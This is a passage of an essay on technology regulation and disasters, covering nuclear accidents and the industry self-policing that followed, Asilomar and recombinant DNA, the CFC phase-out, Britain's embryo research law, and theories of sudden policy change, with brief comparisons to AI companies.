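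The containment building held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor escaped. The two million people living around the plant received an average dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. But for several days officials contradicted one another about the danger, including whether a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode, and about 144,000 people left their homes.

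Three Mile Island was a near miss when judged by its effects on health. Similar malfunctions had occurred earlier at other plants, but regulators missed these warnings because nobody had collected the reports and passed them on.

President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not put safety first. One of the NRC's own commissioners said the agency still seemed geared to nurturing a growing industry. Congress had separated regulation from promotion five years earlier, but the staff had largely kept their old habits. Kemeny's commission recommended a new agency under a single administrator, but Carter kept the NRC and gave its chairman more power.

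The NRC then rewrote its rules, mostly under powers it already had. It suspended new operating licences for months, set stricter tests for operators and ordered changes to equipment and control rooms. Every utility had to plan for an evacuation within ten miles of its plants. The agency also stationed at least two inspectors at each site, expanding a scheme that dated from 1977. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, ranks the accident as the most important event in the history of American nuclear regulation, though it came a quarter of a century after licensing began and did not create a regulator.

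### Why the utilities policed one another

Kemeny's commission had also told the industry to set and police its own standards. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Every two years, INPO sent about 20 inspectors to each plant for two weeks. Many were on loan from other utilities, but never from the one being inspected.

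INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5, for problems serious enough to shut the plant down. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At the dinner for the wider conference, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1.

Companies rarely pay their peers to find fault with them, but after Three Mile Island the owners of well-run plants could see that an accident at a badly run one might close them all. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*. Cooperation was also easier because most American utilities then had local monopolies and lost few customers by sharing what they knew.

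The utilities also had financial reasons to support INPO. Devanney, a pro-nuclear blogger, argues that the Price-Anderson Act had turned the plants into one another's insurers. A 1975 amendment did mean that an accident at one reactor could oblige the owners of all the others to contribute to the damages. The utilities' mutual insurance company, which covers damage to the plants themselves, also charges less to those with the best INPO grades, and a utility that left INPO would risk losing its cover. Congress had passed the Price-Anderson Act to encourage investment, and two decades later the law was helping to support a private inspectorate.

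No law or executive order created INPO, as Devanney stresses, but it had government backing when it first showed its strength. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including workers asleep on the job. More inspections and letters did not fix the problems. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut, and an INPO panel condemned the company's plan for restarting it. By the end of the affair in 1988, several top executives had lost their jobs. Peer pressure took more than three years to work, and it needed a regulator that could close the plant.

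*Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO with helping to reduce emergency shutdowns and radiation accidents. The NRC was tightening its own rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an industry-funded inspectorate can be impartial. Electric utilities also tried to police their own handling of toxic coal ash, but without a strong federal regulator behind the effort. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of that ash.

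The arrangement is now under strain. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that by April 2026 only one of the nine companies in the US government's pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. The NRC was planning fewer inspections, which its chair, Ho Nieh, justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture. But that culture belongs to utilities whose staff remember Three Mile Island or have long worked under INPO, and many of the newcomers have never built a reactor.

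Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, argues that one AI company's mistake could now hurt all the others, as in the nuclear industry, and that AI companies could copy that industry's approach. AI companies do share a reputation, but unlike nuclear operators, they compete for the same customers and have no mutual insurer or federal operating licence to lose.

### Chernobyl and the treaties of 1986

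On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were running a test with the safety systems off when they lost control of the fourth reactor. The reactor exploded and had no containment building like the one that had held at Three Mile Island. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. The Soviet authorities evacuated some 116,000 people that year and later resettled another 210,000. Fallout spread across much of Europe.

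The Soviet government did not warn neighbouring countries. On 28 April workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected high radiation, and Soviet officials admitted the accident only after the Swedes pressed them. The Soviets did not give a full account until a meeting in Vienna in late August.

The treaties that followed addressed this silence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, adopted both at a special session that ended on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The Early Notification Convention requires a country to report what happened, where and when, after any accident that could send enough radioactive material abroad to matter for another state's safety. The convention took effect a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident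 (Early Notification Convention)*. The Assistance Convention sets out how a country can ask for help after an accident. Other parties must answer promptly, but they don't have to provide help.

Neither treaty sets rules for designing or running reactors, requires a country to pay for damage abroad, or penalizes late reporting. Countries can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union kept operating reactors of the Chernobyl type, with some modifications. The last reactor at Chernobyl closed in December 2000.

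The IAEA made even these modest agreements much easier to reach. The Soviet Union was already a member, so neither side in the Cold War had to attend a conference called by the other. The agency employed nuclear engineers and treaty lawyers, and its voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance, published in 1984, and on reporting cross-border releases, published in 1985, gave the negotiators much of their material. Without the agency, governments would first have had to agree on who should convene them, and that alone could have taken longer than five months. It also helped that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, needed to repair his country's credibility. Less than three weeks after the explosion, he called on television for an international warning system.

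In 1989 the world's nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which adopted INPO's system of peer reviews. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, describes both organizations as ways to share good practice and the lessons of accidents.

Governments agreed to warn one another about nuclear accidents within five months of Chernobyl, but took eight years to adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which commits them in general terms to try to prevent accidents. By the time they adopted it in 1994, the Soviet Union had collapsed and Western officials had seen more of the reactors it had built in eastern Europe. Members must have a licensing system and a regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. Every three years they submit reports on their safety measures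 for other members to criticise. The convention covers only civil power plants on land, sets no numerical standards and has no penalties.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut the power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear events, as Chernobyl had.

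Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The United States had ended a similar arrangement in 1974, but Japan kept its own through sixteen years of membership in the 1994 convention, which required members to avoid such arrangements. In September 2012, eighteen months after the accident, Japan opened an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority. The new regulator required existing plants to meet tougher standards for earthquakes and tsunamis, and Japan had no reactor running from September 2013 until August 2015.

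Germany reacted to Fukushima within days, although nothing had changed at its own plants. Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the oldest reactors, and by the summer parliament had voted to close all the country's reactors by the end of 2022. Camacho writes that Fukushima "spurred" this decision, which is fair, but the policy began earlier. A centre-left government had legislated for a phase-out in 2002, and Merkel's coalition had postponed it only months before the tsunami. The accident led Germany to reverse that postponement, and the last reactors closed in April 2023.

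The international response to Fukushima was weaker than the response to Chernobyl. In September 2011 the IAEA's members endorsed a non-binding action plan. Switzerland then proposed amending the 1994 convention to require countries to design new reactors to prevent long-term contamination outside the plant, and to upgrade old ones towards the same goal. The United States and Russia were among the countries opposed. In February 2015 the convention's members met in Vienna, failed to agree on the amendment and instead adopted a non-binding declaration with similar aims.

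| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Half a core melted; no detectable health effects | About 30 early deaths; more than 300,000 people moved | Three meltdowns; more than 150,000 people displaced |
| Cross-border effect | None of significance | Fallout across Europe | Small doses abroad |
| Existing institution | NRC, with licensing powers | IAEA, with the Soviet Union as a member | IAEA and the 1994 convention; a Japanese regulator inside a promoting ministry |
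| Result | New NRC rules; INPO | Two binding treaties in five months; a safety convention in eight years | New Japanese regulator; German phase-out; no new treaty |

The scale of the accident does not explain these results. Three Mile Island harmed almost nobody but transformed American practice, while Fukushima produced no treaty even though it displaced enough people to fill a small city. Chernobyl's fallout gave many governments a direct interest in a treaty, and a promise to report accidents was easy to make. That promise was already in place when the Fukushima accident happened. The remaining question was whether to rebuild old reactors, which would be expensive, and other governments had less direct interest in a treaty because most of the harm had stayed in Japan.

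### Did the accidents make nuclear power too expensive?

Many supporters of nuclear power think that the rules written after accidents did more harm than good, because they raised the cost of an energy source that emits very little carbon. Walker and Wellock compare two New England plants that show how much costs rose. Yankee Rowe's owners applied for a permit in 1956, got an operating licence in 1960 and spent about $39 million, or roughly $220 per kilowatt of capacity. Seabrook's owners applied in 1973, got their operating licence in 1990 and spent more than $6 billion, or over $5,200 per kilowatt. Consumer prices rose more than fourfold between the two openings, so Seabrook cost about five times as much per kilowatt after adjusting for inflation.

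The accidents caused part of the delay at Seabrook. The evacuation rule adopted after Three Mile Island depended on help from state and local officials, who could obstruct a plant by refusing to give it. Massachusetts refused to cooperate over Seabrook, largely because of Chernobyl, and the NRC then allowed the utility to write the emergency plan itself. New York also refused to cooperate over the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which its owner built but agreed never to operate.

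But much of the trouble came before Three Mile Island. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory caseload grew by about 600 per cent and its staff by about 50 per cent, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than eighteen months. Utilities were ordering reactors far larger than any that anyone had experience running. They placed their last order of the period in 1978, the year before the accident, so the accident cannot have caused the halt in orders, though it may well have prolonged it. The NRC went on to license more than 40 reactors in the 1980s, most of which already had construction permits.

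The most direct complaints about the rules come from the companies that had to follow them. In 1994 Towers Perrin, a consulting firm working for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main lobby group, accused the NRC of "pricing nuclear power out of the competitive energy marketplace". In *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), the institute was still asking the agency to drop "unnecessary" requirements. These complaints are weak evidence on their own, but Ivan Selin, the NRC's chairman in the early 1990s, conceded that the agency might have caused some costs that safety did not justify.

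The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* found that the British system puts correct procedure ahead of good outcomes, and that regulators have no incentive to maximise the benefits to society or minimise the costs. A nuclear regulator can expect blame for a meltdown, but probably not for the pollution from a coal plant that keeps running because a reactor opened late or never opened. Disasters worsen this imbalance by drawing attention to the harm from accidents.

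However, some of the safety work paid for itself, because better training and shared reports of malfunctions reduced costs as well as danger. According to Camacho, MIT researchers modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full power. INPO's Jeff Place puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million.

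Germany's phase-out is harder to defend on those grounds. It removed the risk of a reactor accident and stopped the production of new nuclear waste. But Germany closed its last reactors while it was still burning coal, which kills people every year through air pollution, even in ordinary operation.

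## Technologies regulated without a catastrophe, 1974 to 1990

Between 1976 and 1990, governments made rules for genetic engineering, ozone-destroying chemicals and research on human embryos, when nobody could point to a victim of any of the three. The rules ranged from conditions on research grants to criminal penalties. The United States had also licensed nuclear reactors before any reactor accident, but this is a weaker example of regulation without a disaster because it came after Hiroshima.

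### The biologists who stopped their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, heard about the plan and called Berg to object. He feared that the hybrid would get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Pollack later spoke of a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg postponed the experiment.

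Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Biologists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 his committee published an open letter in the journal Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself. The signers, who included Boyer and Cohen, admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

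Every laboratory observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and argued for three days about how to end the pause. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to resume work without the strict categories that one working group had proposed.

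Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later that year, thinks a panel of lawyers did much to unite the scientists. On the third evening, a law professor explained how courts might hold them liable for an accident and suggested that the secretary of labor might write their rules. The scientists became more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next day they approved a provisional statement by a show of hands, with only four or five against, including Watson and Cohen.

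In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each level to precautions. They still ruled out a few experiments, such as copying genes for toxins. They expected to revise the levels "upward or downward" as they learned more.

NIH, the main American funder of this research, turned the statement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. P1 meant ordinary good laboratory practice, P3 required negative air pressure throughout the laboratory, and P4 added airlocks and a shower on the way out. A separate scale covered the bacteria themselves. At its middle level, EK2, scientists had to use a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

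### Why Congress passed no law on recombinant DNA

The guidelines at first applied only to scientists funded by the NIH. Other federal agencies then imposed them on the research they funded, and most companies chose to comply (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). An agency could withdraw a grant from a university that broke the rules, but a drug company that ignored them broke no federal law. The guidelines were therefore not regulation, if regulation means rules that an agency or court can punish companies for breaking.

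Some local governments passed binding rules on recombinant DNA research. On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting about banning the research at Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The city passed an ordinance that stopped short of a ban. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) lists five other towns that passed their own rules and two states, Maryland and New York, that passed laws.

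The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that Congress would eventually pass some form of legislation. Members introduced 14 bills between mid-1976 and the end of 1978, and two got through committee, but neither reached the floor. One obstacle, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, was that the House bill would have let federal rules override stricter local ones, which Senator Edward Kennedy opposed. The scientists had also changed their minds. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reported that the same annual conference that had raised the alarm in 1973 produced a letter to Congress in June 1977 opposing Kennedy's bill, with 137 signatures.

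Few of the biologists at Asilomar knew much about infectious disease. NIH later consulted people who did, and they thought it very unlikely that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could start an epidemic. NIH loosened its guidelines on recombinant DNA research at the end of 1978. By July 1981 it had exempted experiments with K-12, which about 80 per cent of studies used. In 1982 the NIH advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the remaining rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding, rather than make them voluntary.

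This case partly supports the view that regulation needs a disaster, since no accident happened and Congress passed no statute. But the danger also came to look much smaller while Congress was deliberating, which is a good reason not to legislate. If a laboratory had caused an outbreak in 1976, Congress would probably have passed one of the bills, and biologists might have spent years trying to repeal containment rules that NIH could relax on its own.

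Self-regulation also had the drawback of giving the public little say. Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy" and "making it in private". Berg had chosen the guests, nearly all of them molecular biologists, and the conference never formally discussed an open letter from the group Science for the People calling for public participation. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's lasting legacy is this model of scientists governing themselves, more than any specific rule.

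### The aerosol ban

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Measurements by the British scientist James Lovelock had already suggested that almost all the CFCs ever released were still in the air, but nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

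DuPont, which made more than half of America's CFCs, asked for a delay of two or three years in regulation. It warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that DuPont's customers acted before the government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs as propellants, and other companies followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and in 1978 federal agencies banned nearly all the remaining ones.

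This is the period's clearest evidence against the strict necessity claim. Federal agencies banned a major use of a profitable product nationwide because of a calculation. They did so less than four years after the hypothesis, about as long as Congress took to pass the Securities Act after the crash of 1929. The ban also placed little burden on the public, because people could easily buy a pump spray or a stick deodorant instead.

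Extending the ban to refrigerators and foam was much harder. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed this in 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16 per cent of the ozone layer. Two years later the academy lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 per cent. The Reagan administration disliked the idea, and many people had lost interest once CFCs disappeared from their spray cans. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

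### The hole over Antarctica

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, agreeing to monitor the ozone layer and share information about CFCs. They did not promise to cut production, but they authorised the UN Environment Programme to start negotiating a treaty that would. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* points out that the convention came two months before a paper in *Nature* made the subject urgent. British scientists had found that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, far faster than any model had predicted.

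The discovery of the ozone hole ended the political stalemate even though scientists disagreed about whether CFCs were responsible. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one", because it frightened people in a way that a downward trend had not. In the spring of 1986, soon after the Chernobyl explosion, the environmental lawyer David Doniger called for immediate CFC cuts, warning that the world would otherwise face an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump".

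The Antarctic ozone hole had some features of a focusing event. The discovery was sudden, and the public heard about it at about the same time as most officials. But the ozone had been thinning for about a decade, the hole was over an almost uninhabited continent, and people knew of it only through instruments. That makes it an indicator, though an unusually vivid one. Calling it a disaster would stretch the word to include events that need not hurt anybody, and a sufficiently alarming measurement would then be enough to bring regulation.

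Detecting such a loss requires a long record of earlier measurements, and the British team had been recording ozone in Antarctica since the 1950s.

### What DuPont stood to gain

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modelled rising CFC production and found that it would significantly deplete the ozone layer. Steed also believed that strict American regulation was coming unless the industry acted. In September DuPont announced that it would support international limits.

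By then CFCs were a poor business. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity, and their prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. European companies had kept selling CFCs for spray cans, and the Americans had lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them.

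DuPont had identified HFC-134a, one of the main substitutes for CFCs, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. But customers would not pay for it while they could still buy CFCs. DuPont therefore needed governments to create a market for it, and it preferred a treaty because American rules alone would again have favoured its European rivals.

DuPont's executives said that they had simply followed the science. The timing fits that explanation as well as the commercial one, since the company's scientists were studying the chemistry and anticipating regulation in the same summer. Profit alone can't explain the shift, because DuPont had known about substitutes for years and had shelved them. This time it also expected governments to act.

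Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to halve production of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. Scientists established the cause of the ozone hole only after the signing, when research aircraft measured chlorine compounds inside it. In March 1988 an expert panel reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere. DuPont's chairman had recently told the Senate that the evidence did not point to "the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Less than a week after the panel reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries.

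### Britain's fourteen-day limit

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham in July 1978. IVF was then largely unregulated in Britain, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. The baby was healthy and most people were delighted, but some of them were troubled that doctors could now create human embryos in a dish, and that scientists would want to experiment on any that were not implanted.

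In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend a policy. In its 1984 report, the committee proposed creating a licensing authority for both fertility clinics and embryo research, and making it a crime to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. At about that stage the embryo forms its first distinct layers of cells, according to BioNews' *The 14 day rule for human embryonic research in the UK*. The committee was deciding a moral question, what people may do to an embryo, so it would have learned little from an accident.

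In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by a large majority for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the time for debate. The threat of a ban gave researchers a strong reason to want a licensing law. That year their funders and the obstetricians' professional body set up a voluntary licensing authority, which gave Parliament a working model.

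The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, passed in 1990, went well beyond the NIH guidelines. It covers private clinics as well as publicly funded laboratories, and makes it an offence to create or keep an embryo outside the body without a licence. Licensed researchers could study infertility, miscarriage, contraception and inherited disease. According to BioEdge, Warnock later told an interviewer that the 14-day limit was "the only reason it managed to get through Parliament". The fixed limit gave worried legislators a rule that they could explain to voters and that courts could enforce.

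The 14-day limit did not restrict researchers at the time. For decades nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than five or six days, according to BioNews' *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos*. The limit began to matter in 2016, when scientists kept embryos alive for 13 days. The licensing authority recommended extending it to 28 days in 2024.

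But moral unease does not reliably produce a law. An American government report proposed the same 14-day limit in 1979, five years before Warnock, but Congress never enacted it, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*.

### Were these the easy cases?

In all three cases, people who might have fought regulation came to fear something worse. The biologists at Asilomar feared lawsuits and outside control, DuPont feared strict rules that would apply only to American companies, and British researchers feared Powell's ban. These fears partly took the place of the public anger that follows a disaster, but such fears keep people from fighting regulation only when a compromise they can accept is available.

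Sceptics can fairly say that such compromises were unusually easy to reach in these cases. Nick Nuttall, a former United Nations spokesman quoted by the Earth Day Network, says that the small number of chemicals made the Montreal Protocol far easier than a climate agreement. Fewer than half a dozen large producers stood to gain from the protocol. Recombinant DNA research was a small field that depended on government grants, so NIH could control most of it without a statute. The British limit prohibited something that nobody could yet do.

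Still, the CFC case looked much harder beforehand. DuPont spent a decade insisting that restrictions would be ruinous, and its dominance made it a formidable opponent until it came to support them. The substitutes were expensive, but CFCs were such a small part of the price of a refrigerator that buyers hardly noticed. Some customers did not need the substitutes. Many electronics companies that had used CFCs to clean circuit boards switched to water-based cleaners or stopped cleaning the boards. The industry found these savings only once it expected a ban, so a cost estimate made in 1980 would have been far too high.

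Sceptics who make this objection also give up the strict claim that regulation requires a disaster, in favour of the more plausible claim that governments can regulate without one when opponents have little to lose. Three successes are too few to show how often that happens, and scientists have warned about many hazards without getting binding rules. Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate policy would lack the conditions that had helped the ozone treaty, because the costs would fall heavily on particular industries while the benefits were spread widely.

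Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, just as only a few made CFCs. But DuPont had another product to sell when governments restricted CFCs, and it is hard to see what AI companies would sell instead if governments restricted those models.

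## How political scientists explained sudden policy change, 1972 to 1993

Congress created a new agency after the midair collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956, but not after the one outside Washington in 1949. Between 1972 and 1993, several scholars developed models that might explain such differences. They wanted to understand all kinds of sudden policy change, so their models also cover cases like the aerosol ban, in which governments acted without a disaster.

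### Downs on how attention fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to a domestic problem tends to rise and fall in five stages, whether or not the problem improves. In the first stage, the problem alarms experts but the public has not noticed it. In the second, "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", people become frightened but expect a quick solution. In the third, they learn how much money a solution would cost or how much it would change their lives. Interest declines in the fourth, as people grow discouraged and a newer issue reaches its own second stage. Finally, the problem enters what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention" (quoted in Cahn).

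A disaster can start the second stage but can't prevent the third, so reformers have to hurry.

Downs used pollution as his example, and later polls supported only part of his account. Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern* reports that Americans largely stopped naming pollution when pollsters asked about the biggest problems, but support for environmental protection held up. A problem can drop out of the news while most voters still want the government to deal with it.

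Downs relied on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his idea by counting the 2,071 times the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. For the environment it was the 1970s, when two-thirds of the environmental changes took place. In five areas that allowed a comparison, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. Some of that rise may reflect the growth of the federal government, and the counts cover changes to government organisations rather than the regulation of industry.

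Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs had not made clear whether people discover the costs before or after the government acts. The disaster may produce no law if people discover the costs first, but if the government acts first, an agency already exists, with staff, a budget and clients who will defend it after the public loses interest.

### Solutions that wait for a problem

Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) based *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* largely on studies of universities. The paper describes organisations whose members have inconsistent goals, do not fully understand their own procedures, and drift in and out of decisions. Problems, solutions, participants and occasions for making a decision arrive separately in these organisations. Each occasion is a "garbage can" into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have. A solution may exist before the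 problem it ends up solving, as with a computer, which the paper calls "an answer actively looking for a question".

Cohen and colleagues then simulated the process on a computer. Ten decision makers faced ten choices and twenty problems over twenty periods. Each decision maker worked on whichever available choice was closest to completion, and the problems moved between choices by a similar rule. The group completed a choice once it had put in enough effort to deal with every problem attached to that choice at the time. This could happen because the group had solved the problems, because no problem was attached to the choice yet, or because the problems had moved to another choice.

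On average across 324 simulated situations, the decision makers completed nine of the ten choices and left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. Only 40 per cent of the choices resolved any problem. The figures depend on rules that the researchers invented, so they show only that an organisation *could* be busy and decisive while solving little.

If legislatures work even roughly like this, a disaster gives them an occasion to act, and they may well choose a measure designed for a different purpose. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which gave regulators power over air fares, fits this description.

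### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon, who introduced the term "focusing event", adapted the garbage can model to the US government. He interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy, and asked how some issues had won officials' attention while others had not. His 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, reduced the model's four streams to three.

The *problem* stream consists of the conditions that officials have come to see as problems. They learn of these through indicators, complaints about existing programmes and focusing events. Kingdon thought that even a major event might not hold officials' attention for long unless it reinforced a worry "already in the back of people's minds" (quoted in Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016, *Multiple streams analysis*).

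The *policy* stream consists of proposals. Researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and lobbyists try out ideas on one another over lunch, in papers and in draft bills, and combine old ideas into new ones. Kingdon compared this to the "primeval soup" in which molecules collided before life began (passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*). The proposals that survive are technically workable and affordable, and fit the values of the specialists and the politicians who would have to adopt them. Proposals often take years to reach that point.

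The *politics* stream includes elections, pressure from interest groups and officials' sense of the national mood. A new government may want to act on a problem that the old one ignored.

A policy window opens when officials are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal exists and the politics are favourable. Kingdon took the image from space flight, where a mission that misses its launch window has to wait for the next alignment, according to Hudson's *Policy Windows*. A window can close because people feel they have dealt with the problem, because they have tried and failed, or because the event that opened it has passed from view, according to SuperSummary's study guide, *Plot Summary*.

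A pressing problem or a change in politics can open a window, so a disaster is one of several ways to open one. The election of 1912 did more than the panic of 1907 to open the window for the Federal Reserve Act of 1913. An election or a change in public mood can also open a window for removing rules. In 1978 Congress voted to end federal control of air fares, though no crash had prompted it.

Policy entrepreneurs still have to connect the proposal to the problem. They put their own time, money and reputation into keeping a proposal ready, then use whatever problem comes along to promote it. Kingdon compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave". In *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, Cairney and Jones (2016) take this to mean that entrepreneurs can exploit a change in conditions but can't bring one about.

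In Kingdon's model, a crisis without a ready proposal usually leads to no policy change, because attention moves on faster than specialists can design a workable law. Cairney and Zahariadis write that most windows of opportunity close before anyone can use them. They add that officials may keep paying attention to a problem only if they know a solution exists, so the lack of a proposal may shorten the window further.

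The panic of 1907 was not entirely wasted, because the commission that Congress set up afterward produced a plan that reformers could use when the election of 1912 opened a second window.

### How nuclear power lost its protection

Kingdon's model is better at explaining why a law passes in a particular month than why a policy stays the same for twenty years. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wanted to explain both. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) proposed a book about how powerful industries "can be defeated", which appeared in 1993 as *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. Baumgartner and Jones traced issues such as nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and car safety over the twentieth century, using press coverage, records of Congress, lists of interest groups and data on regulation.

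Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, borrows its name from biologists who thought that species stay the same for long periods and then change quickly. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, explains that in quiet periods a small group of officials and companies has a *policy monopoly*. They make the decisions in one place, and outsiders have little reason to interfere because the *policy image*, the way most people understand the issue, is favourable. Outsiders are also less likely to interfere if the subject seems dull or technical.

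People who lose under this arrangement can look for another body with the power to decide, such as a court, a state government or a different committee of Congress. Baumgartner and Jones called this *venue shopping*. If a new venue takes up the issue, newcomers who see it differently get involved, and their complaints give other venues a reason to step in. Each change makes the next one easier, so a monopoly that survived for decades can collapse in a few years.

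American nuclear power was their fullest example. In 1955 Americans were hearing that atomic electricity would be "too cheap to meter". Once the early enthusiasm faded, the public left the details to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the industry and a few congressional committees. In the late 1960s environmentalists, local residents and some nuclear scientists began to question its safety, and licensing hearings gave them a place to do so.

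In the spring of 1971, for example, Daniel Ford, who was teaching himself about reactors, came across an AEC notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice gave the public thirty days to request a hearing on a new plant at Plymouth, Massachusetts. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019), no newspaper had reported it, so Ford wrote to the Boston papers and set out to make sure a hearing took place.

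Other venues followed. Courts made the AEC apply a new environmental law, even to licensing decisions it had already made. More congressional committees took an interest, most of them critical, and state and local governments used planning laws to delay construction. By the 1970s negative articles about nuclear power had begun to outnumber positive ones. In this account, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island confirmed a change in nuclear power's image that was already well under way.

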